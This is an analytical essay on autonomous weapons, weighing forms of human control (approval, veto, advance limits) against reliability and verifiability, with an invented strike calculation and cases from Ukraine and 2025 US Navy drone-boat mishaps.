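# Trade-offs between human control, reliability and verifiability in autonomous weapon design

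## Autonomous weapons and the kinds of human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used some of these weapons for decades, and governments have argued over them at the United Nations for more than ten years. Most of that argument concerns human control, meaning people's ability to decide, limit or stop what a weapon attacks, either in advance or during the attack. Campaigners, lawyers and many governments want to preserve this control. A less familiar question is whether insisting on it can make a weapon less reliable or harder to verify.

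Human control may make a weapon less reliable or harder to verify. A weapon that waits for permission over a radio link cannot attack when the link fails, and money spent on an operator's screen cannot be spent on testing. Australian researchers asked citizens to design two military systems within a fixed budget, and concluded in 2024 that a focus on human control might overlook other things the public cares about, such as whether the system works and whether anyone can check or recover it. But "human control" covers several different arrangements, which do not all involve the same trade-offs.

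### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Phalanx is a large rapid-firing gun that protects warships from incoming missiles. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, described its use to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. When more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm, and the gun targets and fires at them automatically. By Horowitz's count, roughly 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons of some kind since the early 1980s.

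In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen explains how such guns work. Engineers developed the Phalanx and the similar Goalkeeper in the 1970s without artificial intelligence. Once a person has activated the system, it searches for, tracks and fires at anything that matches a profile of, for instance, speed and angle of approach. Operators set the minimum and maximum values. The gun will also destroy a friendly target that fits the profile. People watch it in real time and could physically disable it if it stopped obeying commands.

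Horowitz describes a radar-seeking missile that nobody supervises after launch. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target presses the launch button. The missile flies a certain distance, turns on a seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody can intervene if the radar turns out to be on top of a school.

Horowitz calls this missile semi-autonomous, and his reason shows a weakness in the definition, which depends on what "selects" means. The Pentagon, whose wording Schraagen quotes, also defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further intervention after activation. In a 2015 paper that Schraagen discusses, Paul Scharre and Horowitz argued that someone who fires an ordinary guided missile has a specific target in mind, whereas an autonomous weapon goes after any target of a general class within a broad area. The Harpy, a flying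 munition that circles over an area looking for enemy radars and dives into one that fits its parameters, is the kind of weapon they meant. Without some such distinction, every guided munition of the past 75 years would count as autonomous, and they thought that this would miss what was new.

Schraagen objects that people set the parameters beforehand for both the Harpy and the missile. He has a point, because the specific target exists in the pilot's mind, while the missile homes on a radar that its own seeker has detected. For the study of trade-offs, the label matters less than the fact that no person acts between launch and impact with either weapon.

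Schraagen points out two other consequences of defining these weapons by what they do. First, a weapon can be autonomous without any AI, as the ship guns are. Second, a weapon can still be autonomous if an operator can override it, because the Pentagon's definition expressly includes such weapons. A single weapon can therefore have a good deal of both autonomy and human control.

### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

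Under the strictest form of human control, the weapon attacks only after a person approves each strike. Specialists often call this keeping a human "in the loop". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) gives the example of a Samsung sentry gun that uses motion detectors to find targets by itself but does not fire on its own. Strictly speaking, a weapon that always waits for approval is not autonomous, so a rule that requires approval for every strike amounts to a ban on using the autonomous mode.

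To approve an attack, an operator needs time to look and think, and an interface that shows enough to tell a target from something that resembles one. A remote operator also needs a data link, which carries images and commands between operator and weapon, and it must work at the moment of attack. If any of this is missing and nobody answers, the weapon does not fire. That failure is tolerable when the operator is unsure whether civilians are present, but very bad when a missile is heading for the ship the weapon is defending.

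Under supervision with veto, or "on the loop" control, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. If the link breaks or the operator is distracted, the attack goes ahead, unless designers have programmed the weapon to break off when it loses contact. The operator needs early enough warning of what the weapon is about to attack to be able to stop it. Crews supervise ship-defence guns this way, and because they are on board, they don't need a radio link to the weapon.

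In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt (2023) identifies three situations that make it hard for a person to stay responsible for autonomous systems while they operate. One person may have to answer for many machines at once. The machines may act faster than anyone can comprehend, as when countermeasures fire against a missile attack. Or they may act so slowly and so seldom that the person's attention drifts, as with an uncrewed vessel crossing deep ocean at a few knots. Her missile defence example suggests that a veto over a ship's gun gives sailors less control than it appears to, because they can shut down a malfunctioning gun but can hardly judge each burst.

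People can control an autonomous weapon by fixing its targets, area and duration before launch. This form of control does not depend on a communications link or on an attentive operator reacting in time. It does require people to know the target area before launch and to have good grounds for believing that the weapon will behave there as it did in trials. If a pilot fires at a radar without knowing that it is on a school roof, even an excellent seeker cannot make up for that missing knowledge.

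Limits can also rule out whole kinds of attack. The law of armed conflict forbids a strike if its expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lauren Sanders, a legal scholar and former Australian Army officer, points out that a strike's military value changes with the time, the place and the course of the fighting. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, therefore suggests that those who program or deploy a weapon could bar it in advance from strikes where nobody can adequately assess these factors.

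Devitt has made the most detailed proposal for control of this kind. She models it on the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments she would want once she can no longer decide. An "advance control directive" would record what an autonomous system may do when people would be too slow or too tired to make live decisions. The people writing it would first have to work with the system in development, simulation, exercises and trials. Simulators would slow down fast systems so that people could follow each decision, and speed up slow ones so that people stayed alert. If the system later did something unreasonable, investigators could compare what it did with the directive.

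Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this. Another weakness of the medical comparison is that a patient's directive concerns her own body, while a commander's would govern attacks on other people. Doctors at the bedside also still interpret the patient's directive, but nobody would be at hand to notice that the situation no longer resembled the one the commander had imagined.

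A weapon can pass from one kind of control to another during a single flight. Horowitz told Schneider that Ukrainian pilots kept losing attack drones to Russian jamming. Some Ukrainian weapons can now continue on their own if they lose the data link in the last kilometre, using a trained algorithm and perhaps a library of permitted targets. The pilot can then no longer approve or veto the attack, and the only human control left is the limits set in advance.

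### Meaningful human control

These three arrangements describe when a person can act, but not whether their involvement gives them real control. The phrase "meaningful human control" came into the debate to fill that gap. The campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. The phrase won wide support, but diplomats have kept looking for more exact language. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records them discussing a draft that contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

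Engineers needed a theory of meaningful human control before they could design for it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They begin by arguing that a person's presence is not enough. An operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to control anything. An operator may also influence one part of the process but not a morally more important part, or may not understand what the machine can do. In a statement at the UN talks that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, the United States delegation similarly said that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

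Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their own account of human control on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person controls an action, in the sense that matters for praise and blame, when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while someone outside needs rescue fails the first requirement, because he is not responding to reasons that he himself accepts. A brainwashed man fails the second, because even if he responds to reasons, they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they derive one condition from each requirement.

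They call one condition tracking. A system meets it when its behaviour responds to both the relevant facts around it and the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. The test for facts, which they adapt from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, is whether the system would respond differently if the facts were different. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were absent.

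Good results alone do not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies without error. It was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The moral half of tracking works similarly. The commander has different reasons if the figures at the target are young men carrying explosives than if they are children, and the system's behaviour must differ accordingly. The reasons may be those of designers, programmers or legislators as well as the operator's, so long as they are human and relevant.

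The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand what it can do and to recognize that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. She need not act at the moment of attack. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink, knowing that he would drive.

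Tracing is hard to satisfy because the same person must understand both the machine's limits and their own moral responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know the machine's limits well but assume that commanders will take the moral decisions, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate the machine. Everyone acts in good faith and somebody knows each relevant fact, but the weapon is still outside meaningful human control. Conversely, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions for meaningful human control and be guilty of wrongdoing.

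The account does not require a person to approve each strike. Peter Asaro, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a person must make a decision close to the time of every attack. Roorda holds that commanders can keep enough control by following a proper targeting procedure before launch, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work across distance and time, but they do not share his confidence in existing procedures. A general would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can respect the law in that place, how likely the enemy is to be able to tamper with its software, and whether her staff could deactivate it at once. They doubt that commanders could make these judgements merely because official procedure required it. In 2018 they also held that the robots of the time would fail the tracking condition in unstructured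 surroundings, where civilians and fighters are hard to tell apart.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, and they add that someone may have to set a threshold for how reliably it responds. Reliability and verifiability are therefore part of control on their account. By this standard, a designer who adds a veto button but cuts testing may end up with neither control nor reliability.

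### Australia's system of control

Australia took a still broader view of control in a paper it submitted to the UN expert talks in 2019. Its "system of control", as Sanders describes it, has nine stages. It starts with the strategic priorities of a responsible government and continues through testing and legal review to rules of engagement and targeting directives. Evaluation after action feeds back into all the other stages.

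Sanders illustrates the idea with a rifle. Pulling the trigger is only the last of many human decisions. Before a soldier fires the rifle, a government has decided to acquire it, and others have checked that its performance is as expected and meets legal standards. The soldier has learned to operate it and knows its limitations, and commanders have restricted when and how he may shoot. She writes that with good enough design choices and deployment controls, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

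She finds the approach useful but incomplete. It describes what a modern military already does when it buys and uses weapons, so it needs few extra resources, but an armed force could also adopt it superficially and change nothing. The many stages make it easy for each participant to assume that someone else is responsible for legality. Australia had also not yet set the standards for each stage. Testers can count how often a bullet hits its target at a given distance, but they have no settled standard for how well software must recognise a permitted object, or how dependably it must abort a strike when something else enters the area of harm.

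Unlike the tracing condition, the Australian approach risks diffusing responsibility. Tracing requires one person who understands the weapon and knows that she will answer for it, but the nine stages of the Australian approach could each go well without producing such a person.

Such a broad meaning also creates a problem for studying trade-offs. If testing counts as control, the two can hardly conflict, so the question is settled by definition. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, which concerns how far a system depends on a person (for instance, whether an operator can override it), from indirect control, which concerns how far people can trust its performance. It is clearer to treat testing, legal review and training as evidence about a weapon and preparation for its use, and to reserve "human control" for the ability to decide or limit what it attacks, or to stop an attack.

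### One missile under several standards

A single strike by the radar-seeking missile can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose the enemy has put the radar on the roof of a hospital and the pilot does not know it. Under the Australian standard, humans had plenty of control, because a government acquired the missile, engineers tested it, lawyers reviewed it, and a trained pilot launched it under rules of engagement. Humans also set limits in advance, since the missile attacks only radars within its reach. But no one supervised the attack with the power to veto it. The tracing condition holds, provided that the pilot understood the weapon and her responsibility for it. The tracking condition fails, because the pilot has an overwhelming reason not to hit a hospital and the missile cannot respond to that reason.

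Now suppose engineers add a data link and ask the pilot to approve the final dive. On paper, this gives her the strictest kind of control. But if she has only a second or two to answer, and the image shows little besides a radar dish, she will probably approve, and tracking fails as before. The enemy can also jam the link. With a wider image and half a minute to study it, the same link might save the hospital. Whether the extra control is worth the added vulnerability depends on details like these, which are easy to miss when both cases are simply called "control".

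### Values and the design budget

Value-sensitive design is a method for turning what people consider important, such as control, into requirements for a technology. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn pioneered it in the 1990s for computer systems. Its practitioners identify which values are at stake and who holds them, including people who never use the product but are affected by it. They study how these people rank conflicting values and look for technical features that serve those values.

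Even a firearm's safety catch involves such choices. Many rifles have a separate lever that the soldier has to move before firing, while some pistols have a catch in the trigger that releases as the shooter pulls it. Both designs guard against accidental shots, but the trigger catch allows faster firing by removing a moment of deliberate delay.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their account of control as a set of design requirements with value-sensitive design in mind. Umbrello (2021), in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, adapted the method to autonomous weapons and combined two levels of control, one in military operations and one in design. Critics of value-sensitive design argue that, without some prior ethical commitment, it gives designers no way to distinguish moral values from the preferences of the people consulted. This objection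 is especially strong for weapons, because the people living near a future target are the least likely to be consulted.

Anything the method recommends also uses part of the design budget, the fixed stock of money, weight, power, bandwidth, staff and test time that all features of a weapon share. A data link uses power and bandwidth, each supervising operator adds to the staff, and each week spent testing the interface leaves testers one less week for the seeker. Crowding out means using so much of a design budget on one property that others fall short.

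Reliability, verifiability and retrievability draw on the same budget as human control. Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Verifiability is how far others can establish that a system will behave, or has behaved, as claimed. Retrievability is how far people can bring a system back after use or, failing that, make it harmless. A bigger budget would ease many of the conflicts between these properties and human control, but not all. For example, a weapon that needs a working data link before it can attack has one more way to fail, however much its makers spend on the link.

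## Reliability, and how a data link and an operator change it

A reliability figure is the probability that a system does what is required, and it means little without stated conditions and a stated time. If a drone finds its target in nine out of ten flights on a calm test range, a commander still knows almost nothing about how it will perform under jamming or after two winters in a warehouse.

People often use "reliability" to mean accuracy, robustness or predictability. Accuracy is how close a weapon's shots fall to the aim point or, for target-recognition software, how often it labels an object correctly. An accurate missile is still unreliable if its motor fails to start one time in five. Robustness is how well a system keeps working when conditions differ from the stated ones. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do, including when it will fail. A gun that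 always jams below minus 20 degrees is predictable but useless in an arctic winter.

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that complex autonomous systems may behave predictably in most conditions, but that nobody can confidently say where those conditions end. His example is the first Pacific deployment of the F-22 fighter. When eight of the aircraft crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down, and the air force nearly lost the planes. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would behave there.

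Software that learns from examples can fail in stranger ways. Scharre cites an experiment with neural networks that could generally identify objects as well as people can. The same networks labelled images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals or objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The networks were not robust, and an operator would struggle to predict such mistakes because no person would make them.

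### Completing right strikes and avoiding wrong ones

For a weapon, "what is required" is to complete the strikes that its users rightly want and to refrain from all others. Hall (2017), an analyst of autonomy for the US Joint Staff, combines both requirements in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, where he describes trust as confidence that a weapon will do "what it is supposed to do when it is supposed to do it". He adds that troops who lack this trust will not use the weapon.

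A designer can easily reduce wrong strikes at the expense of missing more valid targets, or the reverse. A weapon that never fires makes no wrong strikes, and one that fires at everything it detects misses no valid targets among them. A single reliability percentage can therefore hide the fact that matters most, which is whether the failures are wrong strikes or missed targets.

Horowitz told Schneider that armed forces have strong reasons to make their weapons reliable, because unreliable or unsafe weapons don't work well and the lives of commanders and operators depend on their weapons. This argument is persuasive for missed targets and strikes on friendly troops, but less so for strikes on civilians, because a commander whose weapon hits a distant school is in no physical danger from the mistake.

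### An invented example of 1,000 strikes

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that commanders intend 1,000 strikes. The machine picks the right target 98% of the time and something else the other 2%. The data link works 85% of the time. When it works, the operator approves 95% of the machine's right proposals and stops 60% of its wrong ones.

If the weapon attacks without approval, it carries out 980 right strikes and 20 wrong ones. If an operator must approve each strike, a right strike also requires a working link and the operator's approval, which leaves 980 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 791. A wrong strike requires a working link and an operator who misses the mistake, which leaves 20 × 0.85 × 0.40, or about 7.

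Designers could also make the weapon wait for approval while the link works and attack without approval when it fails. The weapon could then attack in the 15% of cases in which the link is down, adding 147 correct strikes and 3 wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Right strikes completed | Wrong strikes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon attacks alone | 980 | 20 |
| A person approves each strike | about 791 | about 7 |
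| A person approves each strike, but the weapon attacks alone when the link is lost | about 938 | about 10 |

Human control makes this weapon less reliable at completing right strikes but more reliable at avoiding wrong ones. Requiring an operator to approve each strike prevents 13 wrong strikes but also 189 right ones. The data link accounts for 147 of the lost right strikes, and the operator's mistaken refusals account for the other 42.

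The broken link also accounts for 3 of the 13 wrong strikes avoided, because the weapon doesn't strike when the link is down. If the link worked only half the time, the weapon would complete only about 466 right strikes and carry out about 4 wrong ones. Someone who looked only at the wrong strikes might think this the best-controlled design.

Letting the weapon attack alone when the link fails gains 49 right strikes for each extra wrong one. Whether that is a good exchange depends on more than the ratio. Sailors with 49 missiles heading for their ship would probably accept it, but it looks much worse if the 49 right strikes are against supply trucks and the wrong one is against a bus. If the operator stopped the same attacks, supervision with veto would give the same totals as the last row of the table, because a weapon under veto also attacks when the link fails.

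The example assumes that the machine is just as accurate when the link is down, which may be too optimistic. Enemies tend to jam the places they most want to protect, and they may put decoys there too. If the machine is right only 90% of the time when the link is down, the design that attacks alone in those cases carries out about 926 right strikes and about 22 wrong ones, more than twice as many wrong strikes as before. The design that always needs approval still carries out only 7 wrong strikes. The operator's 60% is also doubtful, because people often accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly.

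Engineers can reduce the conflict by changing when the operator decides. Suppose she approves the target earlier in the flight, when the link works 95% of the time, and the weapon then completes the attack by itself. With the other figures unchanged, this gives about 884 right strikes and 8 wrong ones. That is 93 more right strikes and about one more wrong one than with approval at the last moment.

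The disadvantage is that the operator cannot change her mind after approving the attack. Scharre recounts an incident from the Kosovo war in which an American crew would have destroyed a church if they had had to give final approval a few minutes earlier. On 17 April 1999, two F-15E aircraft set out to attack a mobile radar in Serbia with a weapon that a crew member steered remotely, using a camera in its nose. The picture became clear only 12 seconds before impact, and it showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the weapon into an empty field. The crew's recording later showed the unmistakable outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

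### Scharre's argument about operational risk

The example treats mistakes in different strikes as independent. Scharre argues for keeping a person involved because real mistakes can come in bunches. He defines risk as both the probability of a failure and its consequences. The consequences depend on what he calls damage potential, the harm that a malfunctioning system could do before a person corrects it.

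Damage potential grows with the power of the warhead, the number of munitions on board, the speed of attack, the area the weapon can reach and the delay before someone intervenes. A weapon that fails very rarely can therefore be more dangerous than one that fails often, if nobody can stop it once it starts to fail. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but his argument is about how much harm follows when it does fail.

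He compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars, two of them hypothetical. All four could use the same seeker, and he supposes that the same fault makes each one mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The HARM, a homing missile of the kind that Horowitz described to Schneider, flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area. It will hit a wrong target only if one is in view during the short time its seeker is on, and the pilot can then decide not to fire another missile. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours over a much wider area, so it is more likely to find a wrong target. Each Harpy also carries only one warhead, but if one hits the wrong target, its users may be unable to recall others already in the air.

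The other two weapons are drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One sends target data, perhaps with an image, to a person who must approve each attack. If its first missile goes astray, that person can refuse the next request. The other drone attacks without approval and could keep hitting wrong targets until it runs out of missiles. Depending on its design, it might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and cover thousands of miles.

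Weapons of the same type also share the same software. If a flaw makes one of them attack the wrong objects, it will probably do the same to the rest, and an enemy who learns how to deceive one can deceive them all. Soldiers make plenty of mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time. Scharre therefore wants commanders to consider how much damage all the weapons of a type in use at one time could do together.

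For the invented weapon, an error rate of 2% could mean 20 scattered mistakes in every 1,000 strikes. It could also mean that 49 operations out of 50 go perfectly and that, in the fiftieth, a software flaw makes all 1,000 strikes wrong. An operator who often misses individual mistakes can still end a run of them quickly. Suppose she must approve each strike, stops 60% of wrong proposals, and shuts down the whole operation the first time she stops one. In the operation with the software flaw, the weapon would then carry out fewer than one wrong strike on average before the shutdown, instead of 1,000.

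That result is too optimistic because it assumes the operator has an independent 60% chance of catching the flaw with every proposal. If she misses it once, she may miss it again for the same reason. She also has to recognise it as a general fault rather than a one-off mistake.

Scharre's main military case supports the argument only in part. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18. People were in the loop both times but prevented neither shoot-down. Scharre argues that the crews could halt the system once they realised something was wrong. He thinks the failure that destroyed the Tornado, in which the Patriot misidentified the aircraft as a radar-seeking missile, could well have recurred. A day after the Tornado was shot down, an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his plane. A version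 that nobody could stop might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because no such version was fielded.

A stop button is also of little use to people who do not understand what has gone wrong. Scharre gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators were in the control room with access to the controls, but they took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open, and some of their attempts to help made things worse.

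Better engineering makes failure less likely, but Scharre doubts that it can eliminate failure. He cites estimates that ordinary software has 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, and that rigorously tested software has, in some cases, 0.1 to 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, which would contain about 2,000 errors even at the lowest of these rates, though most would presumably be harmless.

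Scharre's comparison of the four weapons also supports a conclusion he does not stress, that limits set in advance can contain a failure without adding a data link that an enemy can jam. The HARM has no data link and nobody can recall it, but its damage potential is low because it carries one warhead and flies for a few minutes. The number of strikes that can follow from one human decision matters most in the comparison. A designer who cannot guarantee a link could give the weapon fewer munitions or less time in the air, although this would also reduce the number of correct strikes it could complete.

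Requiring approval is much less of a drawback where the operator is close to the weapon and has time to decide. The American C-RAM shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at military bases. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and marks the sky around them as off limits, and a person then confirms each target before the system fires. Scharre considers this division of work close to ideal. But he notes that a human partner adds nothing to a chess computer when each move must be made in 30 to 60 seconds, and may even introduce errors. He sees the same problem when many missiles attack at once.

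### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested data links harder than any exercise has. Most uncrewed systems still depend on a continuous connection to an operator, who flies them, finds the target and decides to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that most of these systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance breaks that connection. In the terms of the invented example, they are weapons that need a person for every strike, and their link is often down.

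According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), Russia and Ukraine have increasingly developed drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023. Machine vision uses software to recognise objects in the camera's picture, so a drone that can recognise its target can keep flying towards it after losing the link to its pilot.

In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who once advised Kyiv, wrote that AI-guided systems can often achieve their objectives with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine (reported in Breaking Defense, *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, 2025). If each target needs one successful drone, eight or nine attempts imply a success rate of about 11% to 13% per drone, and one or two attempts imply 50% to 100%.

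Chomsky's trade press article *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* includes an estimate from Anduril, an American company that makes drones and the software to run them. Anduril said that intense electronic warfare early in the war had left many drones with hit rates of only 10% to 15%. That matches the rate implied by Bondar's eight or nine drones.

The match between the two figures is less reassuring than it looks. Anduril had supplied drones that struggled in Ukraine, and it gave its figure while defending itself against reports of failures. If many drones have a low rate, Anduril's own rate looks less unusual. Bondar's "can often" describes what good systems sometimes achieve, which may be well above the average. Kyiv also has an interest in persuading its allies that its AI works, though that does not make Bondar, a former adviser, wrong. Pilots sometimes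 send several drones at one target because a single hit will not destroy it, so not every extra drone represents a failure.

Neither figure separates drones that lost their link from those that missed, ran out of power or hit a decoy, so nobody can use them to replace the 85% in the invented example with a Ukrainian number. Public link-loss rates and hit rates for drones controlled by fibre-optic cable are hard to find. The two figures also come from 2025 or describe earlier years, and may not hold in 2026 because both sides keep changing their drones and jammers.

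If Bondar's figure is right, much of the gain may come from drones that follow a target after a person has chosen it, so the figure does not show that removing people from the decision makes drones several times more reliable. Her report, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes partial autonomy and calls human oversight critical in decisions to attack. *Defining Autonomy* likewise says that no one has fielded a system that handles everything from finding its way to choosing how to strike, though it describes Russia's V2U drone as the closest so far. Drones that follow a target chosen by a person resemble the invented weapon with early approval, which recovered many lost strikes but left the operator unable to act on a late change of mind.

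Another option is to connect the drone to its pilot by fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Horowitz told Schneider that Ukrainians were working on drones with cables several kilometres long. The pilot can keep watching through the cable and can still abandon the attack in the last seconds, as the crew over Serbia did. Horowitz also pointed out that somebody may cut the cable. The drone has to carry it as well, which leaves less weight for a battery or an explosive charge. Still, a cable improves the link without taking the decision away from the pilot, so human control and reliability need not always conflict.

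A drone that needs no contact with a human pilot can still lose its way if an enemy jams its satellite navigation. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises a Reuters report that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled in Ukraine when Russia jammed satellite navigation. Anduril said that it had since redesigned the aircraft with Ukrainian advice, and that the new version met performance standards in Ukraine and in US government tests of electronic warfare.

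### US Navy drone boats in 2025

While testing small uncrewed boats in 2025, the US Navy had trouble with much simpler tasks than choosing a target. It hopes the boats will eventually move in swarms without human command. Three mishaps became public, in May, June and July. Nobody was seriously hurt, and none of the accounts involves a weapon firing, so the incidents are evidence about whether such a boat would be ready for a strike, not about whether it would choose the right target.

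In May, the Navy was launching 30 boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the incident that November, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces the passage. The boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel worked through the night to tow them ashore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril had misguided the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately.

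Accounts differ on how many boats failed. The Daily Upside, also summarising the *Journal*, says over a dozen were idle. In Chomsky's article, Anduril referred to "several" and said that engineers had fixed a software fault before testing resumed. The company has reason to make the failure sound small, while the sailors had to work among the drifting boats and would have wanted commanders to take notice. Both Anduril and its critics agree that software caused the failure.

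On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a California harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, but did not answer when asked whether it came from a person or a technical malfunction. A command channel that lets people stop a machine can also start it by mistake.

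In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat ran into it at speed, went over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) reports that the second boat approached the drifting one from its right-hand side. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

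Reuters, which revealed the July collision in August, gives the fullest explanation of the causes. A person with direct knowledge told the agency that both the June and July incidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. Because these breakdowns were between two sets of software, a perfect radio link to an operator would not necessarily have prevented them. The source did not say how much each cause contributed.

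That explanation comes from one anonymous person. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the incidents. The Pentagon had reportedly put the Navy's drone boat office under review, so people inside and around the programme may have had reasons to blame one another. Two people also told Reuters that the Pentagon had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause suggests that officials doubted the software, but it does not prove that the software caused the collision.

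In both the May and July incidents, a stationary boat became a hazard to others. Designers often want a machine to stop when it loses contact or receives a command it cannot accept, but for a weapon, too, doing nothing is safe only if nobody depends on it to act and nothing is about to run into it.

Three incidents do not give a failure rate, because the number of successful test runs is not public. The same is true of Anduril's Altius, an attack and reconnaissance drone that crashed twice in US Air Force tests in November 2025. Anduril told Reuters that the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but did not give the results of those flights, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. Flight hours do not show how reliable a drone is without the number of failures and the flight conditions. Anduril is right that engineers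 run tests partly to find faults, so a crash in testing is weaker evidence against a weapon than the same crash in service.

Reuters describes Ukraine's own drone boats as mainly remote-controlled, puts their cost at close to $250,000 each, and credits them with effectively neutralising Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The more autonomous American boats can cost as much as a few million dollars. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Ukraine has little reason to publicise failed attacks. But a lower price can compensate for lower reliability, because a navy could buy 12 of the cheaper boats for the price of one $3 million boat. If each had only a 15% chance of reaching its target, at least one would get through about 86% of the time. This assumes that the boats fail independently, but a jammer that breaks one boat's link to its operator may well break the other 11 at the same time.

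## Whether human review catches machine errors

An operator who approves or vetoes strikes makes a weapon safer if she vetoes most of the machine's wrong proposals and few of its right ones. The 60% veto rate for wrong proposals in the invented example of 1,000 strikes was an assumption. No experiment gives a real figure to replace it, because people's success at catching a machine's mistakes varies widely with the task, their training and what they can see.

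An operator may have information that the machine lacks, such as the recent arrival of friendly troops in the area. She may also interpret the same image more accurately, and recognise a broom that the software has labelled a rifle. If she has neither advantage, her approval adds little except delay.

### Automation bias and lost practice

Even people who could spot a machine's mistake often accept its output without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, acting on wrong advice, from errors of omission, failing to act because the machine gave no warning. An operator who approves a bad strike makes an error of commission. A supervisor with a veto who lets a bad strike go ahead may make an error of omission, because nothing on her screen prompted her to step in.

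Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification.

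Better machines can make automation bias worse. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 proposals, an operator who checks every one carefully will find nothing wrong 999 times and will probably start to check less.

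The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, so the better the automation, the less practised the operator is when she has to handle the cases the machine could not. Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens. She also asked why anyone should expect an operator to judge a computer's decisions if the computer took over because it decides better than people do.

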